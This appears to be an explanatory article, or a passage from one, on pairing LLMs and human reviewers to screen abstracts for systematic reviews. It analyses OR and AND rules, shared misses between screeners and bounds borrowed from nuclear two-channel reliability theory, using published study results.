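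The best series pair (AND) on the development set was GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the "extreme" prompt. Its sensitivity was 99.6%, or 270 of the 271 eligible records. GPT-3.5 had included all 271, so Claude must have missed only one. The researchers did not run Claude with this more promising prompt on the full set, because they selected prompts by balanced accuracy, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally. They used the "none" prompt instead, with which Claude missed 48. They arguably should have given sensitivity more weight when choosing a partner for a parallel pair, so the full-set results may understate what these models could do together.

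### The pairs on the full set

The table shows five of the ten pairs under both rules. The numbers of missed records follow from the published sensitivities and the total of 271.

| Pair | OR: sensitivity | OR: eligible records missed | OR: precision | AND: sensitivity | AND: eligible records missed | AND: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0 | 0.39% | 82.3% | 48 | 9.8% |
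| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 100% | 0 | 0.39% | 90.4% | 26 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 95.2% | 13 | 0.90% | 79.3% | 56 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7% | 17 | 3.7% | 79.0% | 57 | 11.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.9% | 30 | 6.0% | 69.0% | 84 | 14.5% |

The four parallel pairs that contain GPT-3.5 had perfect sensitivity. The sensitivity of the other six ranged from 88.9% to 95.2%. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, Cochrane requires a sensitivity of 99% from tools that replace human screening, while some studies accept 95%. With 271 eligible records, a pair could miss at most two and still reach 99%. The best pair without GPT-3.5 missed 13, which just meets the 95% standard.

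Under either rule, pairing a model with GPT-3.5 gave almost the same results as using one of the two alone. Under OR, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same sensitivity and specificity as GPT-3.5 alone, to the precision published. Under AND, they had the same sensitivity as Claude alone and almost the same specificity (98.3% instead of 98.2%). This is because GPT-3.5 included so many records that nearly all of Claude's includes were among them, so OR almost always returned GPT-3.5's decision and AND almost always returned Claude's.

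GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a better example of two screeners complementing each other. GPT-4o alone found 245 eligible records. Adding Claude in parallel, so that a record was kept if either model included it, raised the total to 254. It also added roughly 400 to 500 false positives across the 23 reviews, or about 50 for each extra eligible record. When both models had to include a record, they found only 214.

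The article's abstract is easy to misread because one sentence combines results from different pairs. It reports 66 pairs with perfect sensitivity, a highest precision of 0.458 that fell to 0.1450 on the full set, and workload reductions of 37.55% to 99.11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in series had the precision of 0.1450 and the largest workload reduction (99.13% in the article's results table), but missed 84 of the 271 eligible records. The pairs with perfect sensitivity had a precision of 0.0036 to 0.0039 and correctly excluded 38% to 42% of the records.

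Removing 42% of the records would still help a team, but about 69,700 would remain, an average of 3,000 per review, and only one in 257 of those is eligible. At the seven minutes per full text cited earlier, one person would need more than 8,000 hours to read the full texts of all the remaining records, so people would have to screen most of the abstracts again.

Sanghera and colleagues conclude that LLMs work best in parallel with human researchers. Combining decisions with OR cannot lower sensitivity, which supports this advice, but the experiment offers little direct evidence for it. The human-LLM pairs involved three people and 800 records, and the pairs with perfect sensitivity probably all depended on GPT-3.5. The limits from the previous section place the sensitivity of a more useful pair, such as GPT-4o and Charlie, only between 91.1% and 100%. On the full set, adding a person to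 GPT-3.5 in parallel could not have raised precision above 0.4%, because the person could not have removed any of GPT-3.5's false positives.

The researchers acknowledge that they developed the prompts on GPT-3.5, which may have favoured that model. They also found large differences between reviews and recommend testing a model on the relevant subject before relying on it.

### Newer models screening alone

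The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Later studies mostly test newer models one at a time. Some report sensitivity close to GPT-3.5's, with far fewer false positives.

In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) used 790 records from a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack, of which 93 were eligible. They varied the number of abstracts in each prompt and ran every setting ten times. With 100 abstracts per prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, while GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%. If Gemini's rates held where one in 440 records was eligible, its precision would be about 4%, ten times that of GPT-3.5.

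Batch size mattered more for the smaller models. GPT-5 mini's sensitivity was 99% with 100 abstracts per prompt, 88% with 200 and 48% with 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity was lowest, at 85%, with a single abstract per prompt.

These results come from one review of randomized trials, which are relatively easy to recognise, and the models may have seen the review during training. The researchers rechecked a human label only when all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 contradicted it, and they changed five labels from "include" to "exclude". This rechecking can correct the reference standard in the models' favour while missing mistakes that the models share with the original reviewers.

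*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three materials science topics, using 200 to 440 expert-labelled records per topic. All five proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had balanced accuracies between 93% and 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol would take about four minutes and $41 to screen 10,000 records.

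A model can have a high balanced accuracy and still miss a substantial number of relevant papers. Li and colleagues also publish two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol that weight sensitivity and precision differently, and these imply that its sensitivity was about 94%, 98% and 88% on the three topics. The 88% is probably based on very few relevant papers, since the model identified only 15 in the whole search on that topic.

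Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be even more misleading. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) reanalysed the results of nine LLMs on a software engineering review with 9,695 records. The most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant studies, while another missed only 5.8%.

Newer models did less well when the criteria required more interpretation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared LLMs with people on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. One reviewer had already removed the clearly irrelevant titles. The lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the 316 records known to be eligible and kept 42% to 45% of all records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57%. The true sensitivities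 may be lower, because the researchers could confirm eligibility only for records whose full text they had read.

The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and had almost the same sensitivity, but they disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible. Combining the runs by OR would have raised sensitivity to about 87%, so even pairing a model with itself can recover some of the eligible records that a single run misses.

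The least encouraging results come from software engineering. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested LLMs on 24 reviews with 34,528 papers, 4,197 of which the original reviewers had included. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed 53% of the included papers and Qwen 3.6 Plus missed 48%. The older GPT-4o missed 34%, compared with 10% in the Cochrane experiment, where it had the "extreme" prompt. On a sample of 1,726 papers, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were barely better than seven older ones. The newer models had an average Matthews correlation of 0.365 and the older ones 0.347, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

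LLMs can screen poorly even on Cochrane abstracts. In a 2026 study by Behrouzian and colleagues, summarised by Huotala and colleagues, GPT-5.1 screened 1,000 of these abstracts with a sensitivity between 32% and 72%, depending on the set-up.

The choice of reference standard may explain some of the variation between studies. In the review of the drug-resistant bacterium, Sciurti and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 2 9B, with a cut-off of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, included 89.8% of the records that reviewers had passed at the abstract stage. With the best cut-off for that review, it included all 25 studies on the final list.

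The share of included papers missed varied much more between reviews than between models. Averaged over the models that Huotala and colleagues ran on all 34,528 papers, it ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. Some reviews had criteria that nobody could check from an abstract, such as the year or place of publication. Huotala and colleagues removed such criteria from seven reviews and clarified others, but sensitivity improved only slightly.

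## When a parallel pair finds every eligible record

A parallel pair loses an eligible record only if both screeners exclude it, so its sensitivity is 100% if they have no misses in common and lower otherwise. The pair can reach 100% even if each screener misses half the eligible records, as long as they miss different halves, but it will fall short if both miss the same 1%.

### What the two sensitivities allow

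As explained earlier, a parallel pair is always at least as sensitive as its better screener. There is also an upper limit. The second screener cannot add more eligible records than it finds in total, so the pair cannot find more than the two totals added together. As no sensitivity exceeds 1,

max(Se₁, Se₂) ≤ Se(OR) ≤ min(1, Se₁ + Se₂)

Two screeners with sensitivities of 40% and 50% cannot find more than 90% of the eligible records, even if they find entirely different ones. If the sensitivities add up to at least 100%, the pair could find every eligible record, but the two figures guarantee this only if at least one of them is 100%. Suppose each screener misses one of 20 eligible records. The pair finds all 20 unless both miss the same one, and since both sensitivities are 95% in either case, they can't be used to tell which happened.

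When two screeners' errors are conditionally independent, the expected share of eligible records that both miss is the product of their miss rates. That product is zero only if one of the rates is zero, so the pair has perfect expected recall only if one screener is perfect. With sensitivities of 80% and 75%, the expected recall is 95%. Such a pair would still, by chance, miss nothing in about 36% of searches with 20 eligible records.

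A parallel pair finds every eligible record if one screener misses none, or if both miss some but never the same one. The second case requires a stronger condition than independence, because each screener must find every eligible record that the other misses.

### A partner for a perfect screener

The simplest screener with perfect sensitivity includes every record, so its specificity is 0%. In the example of 1,000 records, it sends all 1,000 to full text, and adding any partner in parallel changes nothing. The pairs containing GPT-3.5 in the Cochrane experiment were a milder version of this case.

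When one screener already finds every eligible record, adding a partner in parallel can only bring in more ineligible records. In series (AND), the partner can remove ineligible records, and the pair has the partner's sensitivity and at least its specificity. If the first screener includes every record, the pair's decisions are exactly the partner's. Otherwise, the first screener can remove some of a stricter partner's false positives, but it cannot recover the eligible records that the partner misses.

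A team may still want a parallel partner because it doubts that the first screener is perfect. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) tested three LLMs on five reviews, each with 20 to 70 eligible studies. In title and abstract screening, recall ranged from about 90% to 100% for both Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A team that had seen only the best result could have mistaken either model for a perfect screener.

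### Two specialists

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 records are about drugs and half about surgery, with ten eligible records in each half. A drug specialist finds all ten eligible drug studies, wrongly includes 49 of the 490 ineligible drug records, and excludes everything about surgery. A surgeon does the same with the halves reversed. Each has a sensitivity of 50%, but in parallel they find all 20 eligible records and include 98 ineligible ones. If their decisions were independent, their sensitivity in parallel would be 75%. In series they would keep nothing, because they never include the same record.

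Here the second screener adds half of the eligible records. But the pair finds every eligible record only because each specialist finds all of those in one field. If the drug specialist missed one of the ten drug studies, the surgeon would not catch it. The pair could also miss a trial comparing a drug with an operation if each specialist left it to the other.

The right rule depends on what the specialists do with records outside their field. If each specialist includes those records to be safe, both have a sensitivity of 100%, and OR passes all 1,000 records. AND keeps the 20 eligible records and the same 98 ineligible ones as before, so the right rule is now AND instead of OR, even though the specialists' knowledge hasn't changed.

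Real screeners are less predictable than this. Sanghera and colleagues measured how well a model's repeated runs agreed, using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With the prompts they selected, the median kappa across reviews was 1.00 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.87 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 scored only 0.49 in one review. A more realistic model therefore gives each screener a probability of missing each record. If the screeners do not influence each other, the probability that both miss a record is the product of their two probabilities. Expected recall is perfect only if this product is zero for every eligible record, so at least one of the two screeners must be certain to include each one.

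### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

Engineers who design safety systems have studied a very similar problem. Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) starts with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, and the reactor shuts down if either one triggers a shutdown. This is the OR rule, where an emergency corresponds to an eligible record and a failure to shut down corresponds to a joint miss. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults, and it was required to fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

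Littlewood and Rushby explain that two channels that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies will usually fail together more often than once in a million, the rate if their failures were independent. Some emergencies are harder to handle than others, so when one channel fails, the emergency is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. In a model that Littlewood developed earlier with Miller, the probability of a joint failure is the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance of the channels' "difficulty functions", which give each channel's probability of failing in each possible emergency.

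Two screeners can jointly miss more eligible records than multiplying their overall miss rates predicts, even if neither influences the other on any record. Suppose half of the eligible records are hard, and each screener misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall, and multiplying gives 4% joint misses. But they jointly miss 0.25% of the easy records and 12.25% of the hard ones, an average of 6.25%. To calculate this figure, a team would need to know how difficulty varies between records, which can't be worked out from overall miss rates.

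### The bound for a "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by describing the simpler channel in a different way. Instead of its failure rate, they use the probability that it has any fault at all that could make it fail in an emergency. They call a channel without such faults "perfect", and a channel that might be free of them "possibly perfect". If A is the complex channel and B the simple one, the argument has five steps:

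1. Let *f* be the probability that A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and *q* the probability that B is imperfect.
2. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail together with A, so assume the worst: it fails every time A does.
4. B either has a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one emergency to the next. If *f* and *q* are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no further information about whether A will fail in this particular emergency. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.
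5. The probability that the system fails is at most *f* × *q*.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the fourth step with two urns. One contains a ball for each emergency that could occur, and the other a ball for each program that B's developers might have written. Black balls stand for emergencies in which A fails and for programs that fall short of the standard. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and the colour of one doesn't affect the colour of the other.

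In screening, suppose a team believes there is a 10% chance that a very lenient LLM would ever miss an eligible record. An imperfect LLM might miss everything, so if the team uses the LLM alone, it can only say that the expected share of eligible records missed is at most 10%. Pairing the LLM in parallel with a reviewer who misses 20% of eligible records lowers that limit to 10% × 20% = 2%. The reviewer is therefore useful as insurance, even though they add no eligible records if the LLM is perfect.

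However, the 2% is an average. There is a 90% chance that the pair misses nothing and a 10% chance that it misses up to a fifth of the eligible records, or about four out of 20. The team uses the same LLM for every record, so an imperfect LLM puts the whole review at risk.

### Faults that both channels share

In practice, nobody knows *f* and *q* exactly, and one discovery can change the estimates of both. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the system had to do, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for causes that affect both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a cause is present. The bound becomes

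*C* + (1 − *C*) × *f* × *q*

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *f* and 10⁻² for *q* as plausible values for a well-designed system, which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from *C*, so reducing both *f* and *q* to 10⁻⁴ would shrink their product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵.

They also describe Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which needs no assumption about how the two estimates are related. Someone who is 95% confident that *f* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *q* is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

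*C* is probably much larger in abstract screening than in a nuclear plant. Both screeners may exclude an eligible study, however carefully they work, if its abstract omits the detail that makes it eligible or if they receive the same badly worded criteria.

The bound also covers only failures to act. Either channel can shut down the reactor unnecessarily, just as either screener in a parallel pair can add false positives, and Littlewood and Rushby count the losses from these false alarms separately. A false alarm can occur even when a channel works as designed. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The readings were real because the aircraft was stalling, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays.

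### Could an LLM or a person be "possibly perfect"?

Littlewood and Rushby have in mind a channel simple enough to analyse thoroughly. Evidence for its perfection could include a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and final tests without any failures. A single failure in those tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the engineers must replace the channel.

Most screeners miss some eligible records when working alone. In the Cochrane experiment, all three people did, as did every model in the results table except GPT-3.5. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), a systematic review that used LLMs to help screen records, reports a recall of 67.5% for LLaMA 3.3 and 80% for LLaMA 4 Scout. It concludes that neither was accurate enough to exclude records without human review.

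Even a long run without failures is weak evidence that a program is perfect. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a program may pass many tests because it is perfect or because it fails extremely rarely. Under the most pessimistic assumptions they considered, even infinitely many successful tests would not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

They therefore propose a weaker standard, "quasi-perfection", which requires the failure rate to be below some very small number ε. For example, if a reactor protection channel might face 100 emergencies in 50 years, ε should be about 10⁻⁴ to give it a 99% chance of handling them all. If *q* now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound on system failure is ε × (1 − *q*) + *f* × *q*.

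By the same calculation, a screener would need a miss rate of at most 0.05% to have a 99% chance of finding all 20 eligible records in one review. For the same chance across 100 such reviews, the limit would be 0.0005%. These figures assume that the screener's misses are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that strong confidence in a system requires understanding how it works internally as well as testing it, and that this understanding is not feasible for AI and machine learning. They recommend guarding such systems with simpler components that engineers can verify. In the two-channel argument, an LLM would therefore have to be channel A. A better model would lower *f*, but a low miss rate is not evidence that the model can never miss a record.

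Human screeners can't be assumed to find every eligible record either. In a report for EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Parry describes a perception that the reliability of operating crews has a limit and that the available methods may not capture every important cause of failure. Some analysts therefore replace very low calculated error probabilities with a set minimum. A more generous assumption would be hard to justify for someone reading thousands of abstracts.

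Some very simple screeners could qualify. The always-include screener certainly does, and a program that excludes only records published before the drug under review was discovered might. Anyone can check the program's few lines of code, and the main remaining doubt is whether the database has the right dates. It could be a good pre-filter, but it would be useless as a parallel partner because it includes almost everything.

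The comparison with Sizewell fails here. Nuclear protection systems can rely on measurements such as temperature and pressure, so a simple channel can recognise an emergency without constantly raising false alarms. A study's eligibility usually depends on the meaning of its abstract, which no comparably simple test can check. It is hard to see how a screener could be both simple enough to verify and selective enough to be useful in a parallel pair.

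### More than two screeners

A larger group of screeners in parallel finds every eligible record if each record has at least one screener who includes it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same idea to derive a limit on any system that chooses between the answers of several models. Let β be the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The system's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because it has no correct answer to choose on those questions. This limit applies to a majority vote and to a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly.

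In screening, the limit applies separately to eligible and ineligible records. If β is the share of eligible records that every screener excludes, OR has a sensitivity of 1 − β, and no other way of choosing between the screeners' answers can give a higher sensitivity. AND reaches the corresponding limit for specificity. A majority vote can at best equal OR on sensitivity and AND on specificity.

For two screeners, β is the share of joint misses. For three or more, how often each pair misses the same record is not enough to determine β. The table adapts a numerical example from Chen to two teams of three screeners (X, Y and Z) and four eligible records.

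| Eligible record | Who includes it in team 1 | Who includes it in team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | nobody |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both teams, each screener misses two of the four eligible records, and each pair misses exactly one record in common. All the pairwise correlations are therefore the same, and every pair looks independent, since the joint miss rate is ½ × ½ = ¼. But team 1 finds all four records in parallel, while team 2 finds only three. If all three screeners were independent, they would all miss the same eligible record one time in eight on average, but the actual rate is zero for team 1 and one in four for team 2.

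Chen also measured joint failures in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The best model solved 83.6% of 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), so no method of choosing between their answers could have solved more than 94.8%. A statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. It matched the data for pairs of models, but underestimated joint failures by more as Chen added models.

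None of these tasks was screening, and the results depended heavily on question format. At least one of the 52 models with complete results correctly answered each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions. Chen then removed the answer options and had 18 models answer in their own words. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results.

As on a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right answer in screening without understanding the record. Screening is even easier to exploit, because "include" is the right answer for every eligible record. Adding one model that always answers "include" to a group reduces β among the eligible records to zero, but the team then has to read everything. A low β therefore helps a review team only if the combined specificity is still high enough to save work.

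## Why two screeners miss the same records

Review handbooks call for two people to work independently, meaning that neither sees the other's answers. This does not make their misses statistically independent. Both reviewers can miss the same study because its abstract leaves out a detail they need to judge its eligibility.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain about the "profligate" use of the word "independent" in research on backup software. They distinguish three ways two programs can differ: in how they were developed, in the finished code, and in the situations where they fail. Only the third protects the system, and developers can work quite differently yet write programs that fail in the same situations. Similarly, a review team may pair reviewers with different training, or models from different companies, and find that both miss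 the same records.

### Why working separately is not enough

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to make systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why such programs tend to fail together. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and measured the difficulty of each input by the share of those programs that would fail on it.

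For screening, let *m* be the share of all possible screeners who would miss a given eligible record. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A screener chosen at random misses the record with probability *m*.
2. A second screener, chosen separately, also misses it with probability *m*, so both miss it with probability *m*².
3. The expected share of joint misses is the average of *m*² over all eligible records.
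4. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much the values differ from one another.

This gives

share of joint misses = (average *m*)² + variance of *m*

The first term is the rate of shared misses expected if screeners miss records independently. The variance cannot be negative, so screeners drawn from the same population can be expected to share misses at that rate or higher. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the expected rate equals the rate under independence only if the difficulty is the same for practically every input.

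In the earlier example, where screeners missed 5% of the easy records and 35% of the hard ones, the variance is 0.15², or 2.25%. Adding this to the 4% expected under independence gives the 6.25% of records that both screeners missed. Once the first screener has missed a record, the chance that it is hard rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance that the second screener also misses it rises from 20% to 31%.

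*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates the two extremes with a model by Hughes of two emergency cooling pumps that each fail 10% of the time. If a pump has the same 10% chance of failing under all conditions, both fail 1% of the time. If instead 10% of conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none, both fail 10% of the time, so the second pump adds no protection.

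These are averages over many possible pairs, and a particular pair can do much better or worse. Littlewood cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, in which some faults appeared in many versions. If an engineer picked three versions, an input that triggered such a fault could make all three fail or none of them, depending on which three were picked. A review team has only one pair of screeners, and cannot use the average across pairs to work out how often both will miss the same record.

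### Pairing screeners with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends their model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. The covariance mentioned earlier then replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative because an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

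Suppose there are 400 eligible records, 200 about drugs and 200 about surgery. The first screener misses 10 of the drug records and 70 of the surgical ones. The table compares three possible second screeners, each of which also misses 80 records in total. Suppose also that, within each topic, the two screeners' misses are independent.

| Partner | Drug records missed | Surgical records missed | Expected joint misses |
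|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the first screener | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Equally good at both topics | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Opposite strengths | 70 | 10 | 7 |

All three partners have a sensitivity of 80%, but the parallel pair's sensitivity ranges from 93.8% to 98.3% depending on the partner. The two screeners have the 16 joint misses expected if their misses were independent only when the partner is equally good at both topics.

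Littlewood concludes that, other things being equal, two components of different types are better than two of the same type. More exactly, the expected number of records that both screeners miss is no higher for a mixed pair than the average for the two same-type pairs. But if one type is much more accurate, two screeners of that type may do better than a mixed pair.

Different strengths do not help with records that nobody could recognise as relevant from the abstract. If 20 of the 400 abstracts omitted the decisive detail and every screener excluded them, the pair with opposite strengths would have about 27 joint misses instead of 7. Nuclear engineers reduce the equivalent risk by giving the channels different measurements, such as temperature for one and pressure for the other. A review team could perhaps do something similar by giving the second screener the full text.

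Screeners also share the eligibility criteria. Discussing practice records helps them correct misunderstandings, but it can also spread any that remain. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately developed versions of the software for its 777 aircraft because they would have required limits on communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A review team may reasonably let its screeners discuss the criteria for the same reason, even if their remaining misses then overlap more.

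### How much the models overlapped in the Cochrane experiment

The sensitivities that Sanghera and colleagues published are enough to calculate how many eligible records any two of their models both missed across the full set. GPT-4o missed 26 of the 271 eligible records and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 48. Both models missed 17 of the same records, but would have shared only about five misses (26 × 48 / 271) if their misses were independent.

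The table gives the same calculation for all six pairs that do not include GPT-3.5, which had no misses to share.

| Pair | Missed by each model | Joint misses expected under independence | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 26 and 43 | 4.1 | 13 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 48 | 4.6 | 17 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 and 66 | 6.3 | 18 |
| Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 and 48 | 7.6 | 23 |
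| Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 and 66 | 10.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 and 48 | 11.7 | 30 |

In every pair, the two models missed the same records two to four times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even though they came from different companies. Claude missed 65% of the records GPT-4o missed, but only 13% of those GPT-4o found. A team that multiplied the two miss rates would have expected this pair to have a sensitivity of 98.3% in parallel, but the actual figure was 93.7%.

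The correlation between two models' misses ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. As in the salmon example, this seemingly modest correlation was enough to multiply the number of records both models missed.

Differences between the reviews probably explain part of the overlap. The 271 records come from 22 reviews, and if some reviews had vague criteria, all the models would have done worse on those. Sanghera and colleagues found some evidence of this on the development set, where people and LLMs tended to have low sensitivity in the same reviews. LLM sensitivity accounted for about 20% of the variation in human sensitivity (R² = 0.196). The researchers suggest that how clearly and completely the reviews were reported may affect both. This is weak evidence about individual records, because many of the reviews had fewer than ten eligible records.

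Mistakes in the reference standard can also look like shared misses. If a review included a study that did not meet its own criteria, two careful screeners would both exclude it, and the evaluator would count a shared miss. But if the original reviewers and both models all overlooked an eligible study, the evaluator would not count the miss.

### People and LLMs on the same 316 eligible records

The best evidence on pairs of people and LLMs comes from Figalová and colleagues, who used 1,131 records from the review about the social meaning of gaze. The four assistants each screened a different part of the records, so together they count as one screener. The LLMs received the records in files of about 100. Of the 316 records known to be eligible, the lead reviewer, the assistants as a group and each of two identical runs of GPT-5.4 missed between 54 and 56. Because these totals are so similar,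 differences between pairs in how many records both screeners missed must come almost entirely from their tendency to miss the same records, rather than from their individual miss rates.

| Pair | Missed by each | Joint misses expected under independence | Actual joint misses | Records kept by the pair (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer and assistants | 54 and 56 | 9.6 | 6 | 647 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 54 and 55 | 9.4 | 9 | 648 |
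| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 56 and 55 | 9.7 | 20 | 648 |
| Two runs of GPT-5.4 | 55 and 54 | 9.4 | 40 | 548 |
| Lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 | 54 and 51 | 8.7 | 6 | 762 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 72 and 55 | 12.5 | 21 | 820 |

The first three pairs kept almost the same number of records, so they would have given the team about the same amount of full-text reading. But the assistants and GPT-5.4 missed 20 eligible records, while the lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 missed nine and the two human screeners missed six.

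Chance alone could explain the difference between six and nine joint misses. Two screeners who each missed about 55 of the 316 records at random would usually have between 5 and 15 misses in common. The two human screeners' result is therefore consistent with independence, and is not good evidence that people complement each other better than independent screeners would. Joint misses of 20 and 40 are both well outside this range.

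Overall agreement would not have revealed these differences. GPT-5.4 agreed with the lead reviewer on 71% of all records and with the assistants on 74%, but it shared more than twice as many misses with the assistants as with the lead reviewer. Most of the 1,131 records were not known to be eligible, so two pairs of screeners can have similar overall agreement but differ greatly in how many eligible records both members miss.

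All three pairs that include the lead reviewer had fewer joint misses than expected if their errors were independent, and all three without the lead reviewer had more. One possible explanation is that the lead reviewer knew the subject much better than the assistants. Another is that the lead reviewer alone judged the full texts and so decided which records counted as eligible. If the lead reviewer interpreted a criterion too narrowly and excluded a relevant abstract, they might have rejected the full text for the same reason, and the record would not have counted as a miss for anyone. This would make the lead reviewer look more accurate and could hide misses they shared with others. The study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

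The misses of the two GPT-5.4 runs overlapped the most. The second run missed 40 of the 55 records that the first had missed (73%), but only 14 of the 261 that the first had kept (5%). About a quarter of the first run's misses were therefore due to chance variation that a rerun could correct.

Running the same software twice can work much better when failures depend on temporary conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite data from fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The systems survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many occurred only when a machine was in a particular state. Most of GPT-5.4's misses seem to have depended on the record instead.

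The nine screenings, two by humans and seven by LLMs, also suggest that some records were much harder to screen than others. If the screenings had been independent, all nine would have agreed on keeping about 34 of the 316 eligible records, but they agreed on 84. Seven other eligible records were kept by only one screener, when practically none would be expected under independence. The lead reviewer kept six of these and the assistants kept the other, so all seven LLM runs missed all seven records. However, four of those runs used GPT-5.4 and two used Gemini 3, so they were less varied than runs of seven different models would have been.

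### Eligible records that nobody checked

Figalová and colleagues confirmed eligibility only from full texts. They sought the full text of every record kept by at least one of four screeners: the lead reviewer, the assistants, Gemini 3 and the first GPT-5.4 run. All four excluded the other 209 records. Any eligible records among those 209 are joint misses for every pair of these screeners, but they do not appear in the table.

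The six joint misses of the two human screeners are known only because Gemini 3 or GPT-5.4 kept those records. Any eligible record hidden among the 209 would be another joint miss. Six such records, or 3% of the 209, would bring the human pair to 12 joint misses, slightly more than the 11.6 that independence would then predict. For the lead reviewer and GPT-5.4, a single hidden record would be enough to exceed the prediction. The apparent independence of both pairs therefore depends on the 209 containing few or no eligible records.

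Some hidden records may well exist. In a later run, GPT-5.4 screened the records in groups of ten and kept 13 of the 209. The researchers reread these 13 abstracts and found that 11 were clearly off topic. They could not confidently exclude the other two without the full text, which they had not retrieved. At least one of the four screeners had also kept 63 other records for which the researchers could not obtain the full text, so the eligibility of those records is also unknown.

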